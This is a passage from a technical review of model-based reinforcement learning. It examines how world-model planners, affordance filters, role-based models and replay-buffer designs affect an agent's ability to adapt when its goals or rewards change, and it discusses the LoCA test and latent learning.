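Zhou and colleagues state that their method needs recordings with sufficiently varied states and actions. *V-JEPA 2* limited each arm movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were rare in the training data. It also used a camera position that worked well, found by trying several by hand. The model has to infer from the image which way each command will move the arm, and this is ambiguous when the camera can't see the robot's base.

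Alrasheed and colleagues also tested using a model to choose among actions proposed by a robot policy that follows language instructions. At each step, the policy proposed eight action sequences, and the model picked the one whose predicted result was closest to a nearby subgoal. This raised the success rate from 65% to 77% on the main tasks and from 25% to 49% on variants with familiar types of object. With new objects or new kinds of movement, the success rate was near zero with or without the model. The model can only choose among the proposals, so it can't help when all of them are bad.

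### Adding a learned value to the planner

A planner can look beyond its horizon by adding an estimate of what will happen afterwards. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, do this with a learned action value. Their planner looks for the sequence with the highest expected

R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + … + γ^(H−1) R(z_(H−1), a_(H−1)) + γ^H Q(z_H, a_H)

where R is a learned reward predictor and Q is the learned value at the end of the simulated sequence. This lets a short search take distant rewards into account. But Q goes out of date when the goal changes, even if the predicted dynamics are correct.

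Suppose the agent in the four-room building has perfect dynamics and looks two steps ahead. The reward is now 0.5 for water and 0 for apples. The designer has corrected the reward predictor, but Q still contains the apple values. From the hall, going right and opening the door scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Going right and then back scores 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, because Q still gives the hall a value of 1. The agent goes right. In the storeroom, opening the door scores 0.5, but going back to the hall and right again scores 0.9² × 0.9 = 0.73. So the agent goes back, and keeps walking between the two rooms. Without Q, the same two-step planner would fetch the water.

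The outcome depends on the size of the new reward. If the reward for water is 1, going right and opening the door scores 0.9, which beats the 0.81 from the outdated value. An outdated value therefore does the most harm when the new reward is small or lies beyond the planner's horizon.

TD-MPC2 can also handle many goals by taking a task vector as an additional input. Hansen and colleagues trained one such agent, with 317 million parameters, on 80 tasks. All five parts of the agent receive the vector, including the encoder, the dynamics, the reward, the value and a policy that suggests actions to the planner, so even the predicted next latent state can depend on the task. For a new task, Hansen and colleagues start from the vector of a similar task or a random one and then fine-tune the agent, which reuses what it has learned but isn't zero-shot transfer.

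Zhou and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 on their reward-free recordings and had it plan towards goal images. It reached none of the goals in the four environments where they measured success. They attribute this to its latent states, which are hard to learn without a reward signal. The test shows how much the method relies on rewards, but it gives little evidence about how a TD-MPC2 agent trained with rewards would handle a new goal.

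Newt, a successor to TD-MPC2, replaces the task vector with language. According to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Newt uses a single model trained on hundreds of tasks and several types of robot body. A user can describe a new task to such an agent in words, but it still has to predict rewards and values for an instruction it has never seen.

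Planners that start from a goal image face a similar choice. Alrasheed and colleagues suggest scoring action sequences by progress towards the goal instead of closeness to it. One measure of progress is the number of steps left. If reaching the goal is the only reward, this is equivalent to a goal-relative value, because a state k steps away is worth γ^(k−1), where γ is the discount factor. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) keeps the encoder frozen and replaces the latent distance with a learned goal cost. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) replaces the search with a network that proposes actions for a given goal. It reports 86.8% success over four tasks and planning 1.9 to 16.5 times as fast.

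The network in *Beyond Action Prediction* trains on goals taken from later in the same recording, as did the goal-conditioned policies in Sobal and colleagues' comparison. Those policies failed when the goal was further away than any recording reached. A learned cost function could fail similarly on goals unlike those it trained on, and the planner can correct its errors only for outcomes within the steps it simulates.

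## Do models that represent affordances explicitly transfer better?

A planner can waste much of its search on actions that cannot succeed. A learned filter can reduce this waste by selecting the actions that can succeed in each state. The dynamics model then makes predictions only for those actions, and the planner searches only among them. In experiments, such filters have sped up search and shown some ability to handle new objects and rules. Most of these experiments kept the goal the same, so they give only indirect evidence about what transfers when the goal changes.

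### Filtering actions before predicting their effects

In their 2020 work, Khetarpal and colleagues built the filter as a classifier A(s, a, I), which estimates the probability that action a in state s achieves intent I. A hand-written rule supplied the labels by checking each recorded transition against each intent. They trained the dynamics model alongside the classifier, with the loss

L = − Σ 1[ max_I A(s, a, I) > 0.5 ] · log P(s′ | s, a)

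The sum includes only the recorded transitions for which the filter gives at least one intent a probability above 0.5. When the agent plans, it applies the filter first and runs the model only for the actions that pass. Neither the filter nor the model uses the reward, so an agent can reuse both for a new goal if the intents cover what that goal needs.

A strict filter leaves less to learn and search, but it may exclude an action that the best plan requires. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, planning with the filtered model loses at most

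2R_max/(1 − γ)² · ( 2γε + √( log(2·|AF|·|Π|/δ) / 2n ) )

Here ε is the mismatch between the intents and the true dynamics, |AF| is the number of state-action pairs that pass the filter, |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal for some model of those pairs, and n is the amount of data. With little data, the square-root term dominates, and a smaller |AF| helps. As n grows, the agent can use a more permissive filter.

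Their grid-world experiments showed this pattern. With 25 to 200 recorded trajectories, a filter of medium strictness lost the least value, and with more data, permissive filters did better. In other grids, where actions failed half the time, the filter made planning much faster, especially when the grid was more than 15 cells wide. These results concern the speed and accuracy of planning in a fixed environment.

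One experiment by Khetarpal and colleagues tested generalisation to new actions, but not to new goals. They trained models on moves of up to 0.5 units by an agent in a box divided by a wall, then tested the models' predictions for moves of 0.75 units. For a move away from the wall, all five models with a filter made reasonable predictions, compared with one of the five without. For a move into the wall, the models without a filter predicted that the agent would pass through it, while the filter ruled the move out. The filtered models had an easier task because they only had to learn what happens when nothing is in the way.

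Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*, extended the method to options, the multi-step skills described earlier. In their taxi example, an intent might be to pick up a passenger, which the taxi can't do where nobody is waiting. They learned the filter and the option models together and report better final performance and less need for data. Their bound on lost value is also tighter for longer options, because the planner makes fewer decisions over which errors can build up.

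### A language model as the filter

In 2026, Khetarpal and colleagues went from small grids to a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together. A language model predicted the result of each option from a text description of the table. In the "full" version, the planner could try any option. In the "partial" version, the language model first predicted which options were achievable, guided by general rules, such as that a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. In a third version, a program listed the achievable options without error.

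The planner had a budget of four simulations, each up to ten steps deep. The table gives averages over four runs.

| Blocks and model | Reward found in search | Simulations needed | Language-model calls | Steps to finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, full | 0 | over 4 | 40 | over 10 |
| 3, partial | 3.75 | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| 3, partial with perfect list | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |
| 5, full | 0.09 | over 4 | 40 | over 10 |
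| 5, partial | 0.22 | 2.2 | 40 | 5 |

The filter reduced the branches at each step, so the search found rewards within its budget. It didn't reduce the number of calls to the language model, which also had to produce the list. When the robot acted on its plans, its average reward for five blocks was 1.56 with the filter and 0.79 without it, and for seven blocks it was 0.21 with the filter and −0.84 without it.

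Every test used the same instruction and varied only the number of blocks, so the results support the claim that a single description of what the arm can do makes search more effective on larger versions of a task. The tests didn't examine whether the same description would help a robot that has to separate the blocks.

Khetarpal and colleagues also gave the planner the simulator itself as a perfect model and varied the accuracy of the filter in a task with three blocks to stack. Performance fell as the filter got worse, and when the search budget was small, a badly wrong filter made the planner fail catastrophically. The planner can't benefit from an accurate prediction of what an option does if it never considers that option.

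Khetarpal and colleagues propose trying excluded options occasionally, in case the filter has removed one the task requires. Suppose the robot has 20 options, the filter keeps four, and only one sequence of five options completes the task. Choosing at random from all 20 takes 20⁵ = 3.2 million attempts on average. Choosing at random from the filtered four takes 4⁵ = 1,024 if they include every required option, but the robot never succeeds if one is missing. If the robot picks an excluded option one time in five, it needs 50,000 attempts on average when one required option is missing and 3,125 when none is. Khetarpal and colleagues also describe an adaptive version that works without knowing the best rate in advance. For sequences of five, it takes at most about 35 times as many attempts as the best fixed rate.

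This safeguard matters most when the goal changes, because an option that was useless before may now be essential. With the safeguard, an agent whose filter was built for fetching apples would still open the storeroom door in some of its searches and could find the water.

### Actions that unlock other actions

What an agent can do often depends on what it has already done. If a door is locked, for example, taking the key lets the agent open it later. A planner that looks several steps ahead has to predict such changes in what the agent can do.

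*AGWM* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds a graph of prerequisites to a recurrent world model based on DreamerV3. For each tool or ability, the graph records whether the agent has it and, if not, whether the agent has met all the prerequisites. The model predicts how each action changes the graph and uses the graph to predict the next observation. A fixed rule stops an ability from becoming active in an imagined trajectory before its prerequisites are met.

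They compared this model with the same world model without the graph. The table gives the average error over eight imagined steps, multiplied by 1,000. The errors can be compared only within a row.

| Environment | Without graph | With graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relay (each item reveals the next) | 621.3 | 6.11 |
| Cascade (a longer chain of items) | 205.6 | 16.78 |
| KeyDungeon (a key opens a door) | 10.64 | 5.63 |
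| Crafter (survival game, images) | 5.07 | 5.56 |
| Craftax (survival game, symbols) | 0.0041 | 0.0894 |

The graph helped greatly in Relay and Cascade, which Zhang and colleagues designed so that every unlocking visibly changes the picture. In Crafter and Craftax, where making a tool may change only a small icon or a few symbols, the error was higher with the graph. The advantage wasn't consistent even in KeyDungeon. In a separate test of how much data the models need, the models with and without the graph had almost the same error when trained on the full training set.

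Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise actions that change what is possible. In Craftax, the model with the graph scored 98.6% and the one without it scored 2.5%. In Crafter, the model with the graph scored 0%. The Craftax gap may partly reflect extra training, because they trained the first model to make this distinction, using labels from the environment's true state, but for the second they only trained a linear probe on its finished latent states.

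The evidence on transfer comes from tests with rules that were absent from the model's training. In KeyDungeon, the model identified 90.9% of the relevant actions when keys and doors had new colour combinations, and 100% in a new kind of chain. In Craftax, it trained on the first two levels of tools and scored 87.9% on the next two. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the comparison model on these tests. They also designed the graph for each environment by hand, so they supplied part of the structure that transferred. The tests changed the rules and measured predictions, so they don't show whether an agent would earn more reward or adapt better to a new goal.

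Giving the model a wrong graph also increased its error. On KeyDungeon, the error was 5.23 with the predicted graph, 4.95 with the true graph and 9.19 for the model without a graph. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the graph with zeros, the error rose to 19.54. The model had learned to rely on the graph but had never seen an all-zero one in training, so it had not learned to handle a missing graph.

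### Familiar objects with new functions

A filter can also fail because it associates possibilities with the wrong objects. An agent may have learned that trees give wood, but the useful general fact is that some objects give a resource to anyone with the right tool. *RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores this kind of fact as a role. A role has parameters, such as the resource and the required tool, and the model's rules refer to roles instead of named objects. The rules therefore stay fixed when an object's behavior changes. If stone starts to yield diamonds, the agent changes one parameter, and if an object starts to do something different altogether, the agent gives it another role.

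The test used MARS, a survival game with a default world and seven variants. The variants change the terrain, the conditions for survival, what each task requires, or a combination of these. For example, cows may become hostile. The agent pursues the same 22 achievements in every world.

A large language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the roles and rules over up to five episodes in the default world. A smaller model then played the variants, updating its beliefs about which object has which role. Xiao and colleagues compared the system with five others. ReAct reasons before each action but learns nothing in advance. IFR, PoE-World and WALL-E learn rules or small programs in each variant before the test. WorldCoder writes a program in the default world and revises it in the new one. The table shows the average reward over the seven variants for two models that played the game.

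| System | Learning before the test | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | None | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| IFR | Five episodes in each variant | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| PoE-World | Five episodes in each variant | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| WALL-E | Five episodes in each variant | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| WorldCoder | Up to five episodes in the default world | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| RoleWorld | Up to five episodes in the default world | 6.5 | 8.1 |

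RoleWorld did best on average with both models, even against systems that had practised in the variants. Its lead over IFR was much smaller with the stronger model.

In further tests with Qwen3-8B, when only the terrain changed, the agent did about as well with its original knowledge frozen (9.7) as when it could update it (9.4). When task requirements changed, the agent scored 0.9 with frozen knowledge, 1.4 when it could update only the parameters, and 6.8 when it could also reassign roles. This is good evidence that separating functions from objects helps an agent adapt when functions shift to different objects.

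But roles alone don't explain RoleWorld's lead over WorldCoder. RoleWorld also includes a "skill", a program with instructions that organises the information about roles and encourages the agent to test uncertain beliefs. Without the skill, the agent still received the requirements and predicted effects of its actions, but its average reward fell from 6.5 to 1.2, close to the 1.0 of a model acting with no role information. A hand-designed planner using the same roles averaged 12.2.

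This experiment changed the dynamics but not the values of the achievements, so it is closer to transition revaluation than to reward revaluation. The roles and rules contain no reward, so an agent could in principle use them for other goals. The skill might transfer less well because GPT-5.6 Sol developed part of it from records of an agent pursuing these 22 achievements.

### Possibilities as an input to value

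Knowing what is possible can also improve value estimates. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, using ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, the agent receives its latest observations and a list of available actions. A separate network, the critic, receives the same text and estimates the probability that the agent's current policy will complete the task.

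At each step, the policy proposed four actions. Gao and colleagues tried each one in a copy of the game, used the critic to estimate the value of the resulting text, and carried out the action with the highest value. They also altered the text to see which parts the critic needed, and tried a learned world model in place of the copied game. The policy and the critic stayed the same throughout.

| How the agent chose among its four proposals | Success in 274 games |
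| --- | --- |
| Most frequent proposal | 56.9% |
| Value of the true next observation, with the new action list | 70.4% |
| Value of the true next observation, with the old action list | 65.3% |
| Value of the true next observation, without newly revealed objects | 59.1% |
| Value of the predicted next observation, with the old action list | 66.4% |

Pairing a correct observation with an out-of-date list of actions reduced success by about five percentage points, or 14 games. The critic's estimate therefore depended partly on information about what the agent could do next. The critic had trained on lists that matched the observations, so it may have handled the mismatch badly, which could explain some of the loss. With the same old list, the world model's predictions worked about as well as true observations, so a model that also predicted the new list might close much of the remaining gap.

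How much the available actions affect a state's value depends on the goal. In the four-room building, a jammed door makes the storeroom worthless when the goal is water but doesn't change its value when the goal is the apple. A critic trained only with the apple as the goal could therefore ignore whether "open" is an available action.

Gao and colleagues give a similar example from ScienceWorld, a harder text game. The agent had to focus on a non-living thing, a choice it couldn't undo, and then move that thing into a box. The game continues if the agent focuses on air, but the agent can't put air in a box. The critics gave the predicted result of focusing on air a value between 0.03 and 0.34, compared with 0.54 to 0.80 for going to the hallway. When Gao and colleagues continued the game from each point, the agent succeeded in none of 24 attempts after focusing on air and 19 of 24 after going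 to the hallway.

They then used such comparisons to train the policy itself. With a similar amount of real experience, its success rate in ALFWorld was 87.5%, compared with 63.5% under PPO, a standard training algorithm. In ScienceWorld it was 52.9%, compared with 39.3% under PPO. This is evidence that predicted consequences help an agent learn the tasks it trains on. The ALFWorld test games were new but used the same six task types as the training games, so they didn't test the critic on a new kind of goal.

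## Why do agents fail when the reward changes, even after seeing what they need?

An agent can know where everything is, see that a reward has changed, and still act as if it hadn't. Most of the planners described so far received their new goal from a user or designer. An agent that has to discover the change from its own rewards must also correct the right part of what it has stored and work out how the correction affects places it hasn't visited since.

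### The Local Change Adaptation test

To measure this ability, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, a form of reward revaluation inspired by neuroscience experiments on humans and animals. An episode can end in either of two places, on opposite sides of the environment. Around one of them is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. Training has three phases:

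1. The agent starts anywhere. Reaching the place inside the zone gives a reward of 4, reaching the other place gives 2, and everything else gives 0.
2. The reward of 4 drops to 1, and every episode now starts inside the zone.
3. The rewards stay at 1 and 2, and the agent starts anywhere again.

Nobody tells the agent that the reward has changed. The reward changes in one place, but this reverses the best policy almost everywhere outside the zone.

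Suppose we add a porch to the four-room building, between the hall and the apple room. The porch door locks behind the agent, so it can only go on to the apple. Apples give a reward of 4 and water gives 2. With γ = 0.9, going left from the hall is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and going right to the water is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The apple's reward then drops to 1, and the agent now starts every episode in the porch. Going left from the hall is now worth only 0.9, so the agent should go right, but it no longer gets to try either action.

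Ordinary relearning can't help in the second phase, because a model-free agent updates only the values of actions it takes. It takes none in the hall, so its value for "left" stays at 3.6. An agent with a model already knows that "left" leads to the porch and that there is water behind the storeroom door, and it can combine this knowledge with the new reward. In the third phase, almost any learning agent will improve, because it can try everything again.

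In the original test, van Seijen and colleagues regularly paused training in the third phase and recorded the fraction f of test episodes in which the agent reached the better place in time. They defined the LoCA regret as

regret = Σ (1 − f_i) · Δ

where f_i is the result of the i-th evaluation and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that has already adapted has a regret of 0. In a small grid world, a planner that recomputed all its values at every step achieved this, even when its model learned ten times more slowly or had to deal with five times as many states. Sarsa(λ), a standard model-free method, had a regret of 14,920 steps. So the test can identify the use of a model even when the model learns slowly.

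Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the scoring. In every phase, they compare the agent's average return with that of the best policy, using starting points from all over the environment. An agent counts as adaptive if it gets close to the best return in both of the first two phases. If it never masters the first phase, the test is inconclusive. They use the third phase only to check for simpler problems, such as a learning rate that has decayed too far for the agent to learn anything new.

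### Three similar planners

Wan and colleagues showed how much small design choices matter by comparing three planners in a grid world where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. Each planner learned a table of transitions and rewards, and updated one stored state value per time step. They differed as follows:

| Planner | What its model predicts | Which state's value it updates | Adapted in the second phase |
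| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random-state | The next state and reward | A randomly chosen state | Yes |
| Current-state | The next state and reward | The state the agent is in | No |
| Two-step | The state two steps later and the rewards on the way | A randomly chosen state | No |

All three learned the first task about equally well, so a researcher would have had no reason to prefer one based on learning speed alone.

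The random-state planner adapts because it also updates places the agent isn't visiting. In the building, it sometimes recomputes the value of the hall or the storeroom from its model. After a few rounds, the storeroom is worth 2 and the hall is worth 1.8, and the agent goes right.

The current-state planner fails because its values are out of date everywhere outside the zone. It has corrected the value of the porch to 1, but the hall still has its old value of 3.6, and the storeroom still has 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 because the agent used to go back from there for the apple. In the hall, the planner looks one step ahead and gives "left" 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and "right" 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92, so it goes right. In the storeroom, opening the door is worth 2 but going back seems to be worth 3.24, so it goes back. Learning is switched off during evaluation, so the agent keeps walking between the two rooms. The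 planners that failed in the grid world also mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, so their average return was lower than that of Sarsa(λ), which still went for the old reward and collected 1.

The two-step planner has a different problem. What happens two steps later depends on the agent's second action as well as its first, and the model learned its predictions while the agent was fetching apples. It therefore predicts that an agent that goes right will be back in the hall two steps later. Its stored reward for going left also still includes the old apple, because the agent has not gone left from the hall since the change. But correcting that reward to 0.9 wouldn't be enough. Once its values had settled, the planner would value the hall at 0.9 and going right at 0.9² × 0.9 = 0.73, so it would still go left. Successor features learned for a single policy have the same weakness.

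In earlier grid-world tests, van Seijen and colleagues measured how this problem grows when a model predicts further ahead. The table gives the regret, in training steps, for agents that learned the new task from scratch and for agents that had gone through the first two phases.

| Model predicts | From scratch | After the first two phases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step ahead | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 steps ahead | 40,250 | 24,870 |
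| 5 steps ahead | 34,510 | 34,770 |

The five-step model learned fastest from scratch, but its earlier training gave it no advantage. Predictions that assume a particular policy can therefore speed up learning on one task but slow adaptation to the next.

### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

MuZero was the first large agent evaluated with the test. Van Seijen and colleagues used a version of Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, and added a second place to finish at the bottom. With the best settings they tried, MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). MuZero with those settings learned more slowly than Sarsa(λ) from scratch (15,210 steps against 12,550), so its lower regret after the first two phases suggests that it was reusing something it had learned. But its regret was still well above 0, even though the task was simple.

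The reason MuZero fell short is less certain. Wan and colleagues partly blame its value function, because MuZero computes training targets only for states on the trajectories it follows, much like the current-state planner. Van Seijen and colleagues suspect the cause is its reliance on predictions tied to its policy. Neither group changed these parts of MuZero to see whether it would adapt.

Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet, which plans by searching through action sequences with its learned model, and DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. Each agent controlled a simulated two-joint arm using camera images and had to keep the arm's tip on one of two targets. Both agents learned the first task, but neither adapted to the second.

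These failures need another explanation. Both agents train their models to predict observations, so, unlike MuZero, they don't depend on value equivalence. PlaNet also has no learned value function that could go out of date. Wan and colleagues found that the agents' models predicted the wrong rewards.

### Too much memory or too little

Agents like these store their experience in a replay buffer and train their models on random samples from it. A full buffer usually discards its oldest samples, but in the second phase a large buffer still contains many samples in which the first target gives a reward of 4. Wan and colleagues call the result interference from the old task.

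A model that minimises its squared error on contradictory samples predicts their average. If a fraction p of the samples for the first target come from before the change, the average is

4p + 1 · (1 − p) = 1 + 3p

The predicted reward is above 2, the reward for the other target, when more than a third of the samples are old. An agent that planned perfectly with this prediction would still choose the wrong target. In a later experiment with DreamerV2 and a large buffer, the predicted reward was about 2.5 at the end of the second phase, the value an equal mixture of old and new samples would give.

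Clearing the buffer causes the opposite problem. Wan and colleagues emptied it at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour. DreamerV2 then correctly predicted a reward of 1 for the first target, but its predictions for the rest of the environment were wrong. All its new samples came from inside the zone, and training a neural network on some inputs can change its outputs for all the others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In the building, the agent would learn that apples are now worth 1 and forget that there is water behind the door.

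Wan and colleagues identify four ways agents fail: they update values only where they are, their predictions assume the old policy, old samples interfere with learning, and they forget. A larger buffer reduces forgetting but makes interference worse.

The conflict isn't inherent in learning a model. Wan and colleagues built a planner with a linear model whose inputs were mostly zeros, so learning about one position changed the predictions for only a few others. It came close to the best return on Mountain Car in the second phase. It had to plan from situations it had actually encountered, because an older version that planned from artificial ones failed. But when they replaced the linear functions with neural networks, no buffer size or sampling method they tried made the agent adapt well. With longer training in the second phase, the model completely forgot the reward at the bottom of the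 hill.

### Forgetting only what is nearby

An agent could avoid both problems by deleting only the samples that new experience contradicts. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) approximate this in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. When their agent adds a sample, it finds the stored samples that start from nearby states and, if there are already enough of them, removes the oldest. In the building, samples from new visits to the porch would replace those from old visits, while the samples from the hall and the storeroom would stay.

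The agent has to learn which states are near each other. At the start of training, it moves at random and trains a network f to minimise

Σ ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + ( β − Σ ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖² )²

Here s′ is one action away from s, the states s̄ are other states drawn from the data, and β is a positive number. The first term pulls neighbouring states together, and the second keeps the others apart, at a total squared distance close to β.

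PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences, so deleting single samples would leave gaps. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues instead kept these agents' sequences and marked the old rewards in them as missing. The agents could then keep learning the dynamics from old experience without learning its outdated rewards.

With this buffer, PlaNet and DreamerV2 both came close to the best return in the second phase. DreamerV2's predicted reward for the first target fell to about 1, and it retained what it had learned about the other target. A simpler agent with a neural-network model also adapted on Mountain Car and in a small grid world. It needed about 30,000 stored samples on Mountain Car, where the best ordinary buffer failed even with 4.5 million.

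The conflict between interference and forgetting also appeared over time in the grid world. In the second phase, agents with very large ordinary buffers came close to the best return once new samples of the changed reward outnumbered the old ones, but then got worse as the buffer lost its samples from the rest of the grid. These agents would have looked adaptive if the experiment had ended at their peak.

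This is good evidence that PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed this test because of bad memory management, not planning. Local forgetting may not be enough elsewhere, because these environments were easy to explore by moving at random and the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. If a change in the dynamics altered which states are near each other, the agent would have to relearn its measure of distance.

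In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup describe an agent that sorts states into regions by reward and has a separate reward predictor for each region. When it gets an unexpected reward, it deletes the samples for that region and retrains only that region's predictor, leaving the encoder and the dynamics unchanged. These agents adapted faster than those with local forgetting, including in harder versions of the test with noisy rewards and a slippery zone. Sorting by reward suits this test because it has only three levels of reward, but when the goal changes, an agent may need to distinguish between states that previously gave no reward.

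An older experiment gives a simpler example of the advantage of keeping rewards and dynamics separate. *Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation* (2018) describes an agent that keeps separate statistics on rewards and transitions. In a maze where some arms gave a reward of 1 and others a penalty of 1, the researchers swapped the rewards and penalties after 200,000 steps. The agent recovered quickly with either of two memory sizes, whereas the two comparison methods adapted faster with the smaller one. But the agent could still start anywhere in the maze after the swap, so it didn't have to work out the consequences for places it could no longer visit.

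### Have newer agents solved the problem?

No one appears to have published LoCA results for DreamerV3 or any later agent. Alver and colleagues cite DreamerV3, but they took their baselines and settings from the 2023 experiments with DreamerV2. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) still relies on Wan and colleagues' results, and concludes from them that learning a model and planning with it don't guarantee that an agent will revise the right beliefs and keep the rest. It cautions that the test covers only one narrow kind of change.

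Recent experiments with DreamerV3 mostly change the dynamics rather than the reward. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained a simulated two-legged walker, then either doubled gravity or halved the strength of its motors. One version of the agent kept its whole replay buffer. Another kept its networks but only the latest 10,000 of about 150,000 samples. A third kept its data but started again with a new dynamics model. The table shows the average return between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change.

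| Change | Kept all data | Deleted old data | New dynamics model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gravity doubled | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Motors at half strength | 173 | 467 | 440 |

Old data therefore also hold back DreamerV3, at least after a severe change. But when gravity was 1.5 times normal, the agent that kept all its data recovered to about 900, while the one that deleted its old data reached only about 716. Much of the old experience was still useful. A LoCA change leaves even more of it valid because only one reward differs, so deleting nearly everything would probably do harm. Yang tested one task, and all three runs for each change started from the same trained agent.

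Two other studies with DreamerV3 deal with changed dynamics rather than changed rewards. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) updates only the dynamics after a change and freezes the encoder and the reward predictor. An agent facing a new reward would need to do the reverse, updating its reward predictions and freezing the dynamics, which is close to what Alver and colleagues did. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that robots adapted to changed dynamics, and leaves changes of reward to future work. *Mars* (2024) introduced the survival game later used to test RoleWorld. The paper reports that DreamerV3 earned an average reward of 11.5 in the default world it had trained in but between 1.2 and 6.4 in the seven variants. These tests don't isolate the agent's use of its model,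 but they give no reason to assume that DreamerV3 would pass LoCA unaided.

Outdated knowledge also causes failures in other kinds of systems. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) compares agents that revise one world model as a system changes with agents that rebuild it each time. Revising worked better on average, but in the last of four versions of the system, rebuilding worked better with all three underlying models tested. The revised world model had kept a rule that no longer applied and continued to predict its effect.

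### What rats learn without a reward

In LoCA, the agent earned both rewards many times before one of them changed. An agent may also have to use something it saw but never had a reason to pursue. Psychologists studied this in rats as latent learning, an idea that Hugh Blodgett introduced in 1929 and Edward Tolman developed in a 1948 paper.

Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters later returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, the rats hurried to whichever they needed. They had learned where the food and water were before they needed either. An agent that had learned values only for its current goal could not have done this.

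In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that most AI systems lack the ability to learn information that the current task doesn't require but a later one might. They describe training as a set of examples that each combine some inputs x, a task cue t and the correct output f(x, t). In a maze, x is what the agent has seen, t might be "go to the blue pyramid", and f(x, t) is the best next action. Training on this example teaches the network what to do for the blue pyramid. The same observations may also show the way to a red sphere, but nothing in the example trains the network to use that information if the cue changes to "go to the red sphere".

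### Objects the agent has only passed by

Lampinen and colleagues tested this in mazes of small rooms, with 20 objects in each maze. Fifteen of the objects served as goals during training, and the agent only passed by the other five. These five were different in each maze, so an agent could have practised reaching a red sphere in one maze and only walked past it in another. The agent saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it, so it usually had to remember where an object was.

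One kind of agent learned by reinforcement learning from images and had to reach five goals in a row in each episode. The other was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learned by imitating the best routes through mazes drawn in text characters. Both learned to reach the 15 training goals from new starting points, but they did much worse when the goal was one of the five other objects. Even their successes on those objects may not reflect memory, because an agent that just wanders around will sometimes come across the right one.

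Missing information in the training signal can't fully explain this result, because both agents also learned to predict or reconstruct what they observed, including the objects they passed. Reconstruction doesn't seem to be enough, since a network may encode an object to reconstruct it and still not use that information to choose a route. But neither agent searched ahead through a learned model, and Lampinen and colleagues didn't test whether a planner trained on the same episodes would have found the objects.

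They then gave the agents access to past episodes during both training and testing. An "oracle", a procedure built with information about which episodes were relevant, put at least one relevant episode into the agent's context, which the network can consult while it acts. The reinforcement-learning agent also received some irrelevant episodes, while the imitation agent received only relevant ones. Both agents now reached the five objects significantly more often, though still much less often than the training goals. Besides finding an object in an old episode, an agent must turn what it finds into a long series of actions.

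### Knowledge that works only in context

Two text tasks show the same gap without any navigation. In one, Lampinen and colleagues generated 4,096 codebooks, each replacing 40 symbols with others. Some training documents listed a codebook's definition, some used the codebook to encode a message, and some did both. For certain codebooks, a few symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message.

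The trained transformer could reproduce the definitions of these codebooks. It could also encode messages with the unused symbols if the definition was in its context. But when it received only the codebook's name and had to use the definition it had stored to encode such a message, its accuracy was close to zero.

The other task used facts about 1,000 made-up entities, such as "X contains Y" and its reverse, "Y is a subset of X". Training included 20,000 facts in one direction and 19,800 of their reversals. The model again scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals, although it could reverse a fact that was in its context. Other researchers had already found this failure in large language models and named it the reversal curse.

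Retrieving the relevant documents largely solved both problems, but only if the model had learned in training how to use them. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the documents that normally gave some facts in both directions, the model with retrieval scored only about 12% on the missing reversals. In the codebook task, it scored about 6% without documents that contained both a definition and a message. The reinforcement-learning agent with retrieval likewise failed on the five objects if each of its training episodes had only one goal. An agent apparently has to practise using earlier parts of an episode for a later goal before it can use a retrieved episode that way.

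Lampinen and colleagues tested whether retrieval helped simply because the models processed more text. They trained on larger batches and retrieved irrelevant documents, but neither had much effect on the missing cases. A more serious limitation is that an oracle supplied the useful episode, whereas a deployed agent would have to find it by itself, perhaps among millions.

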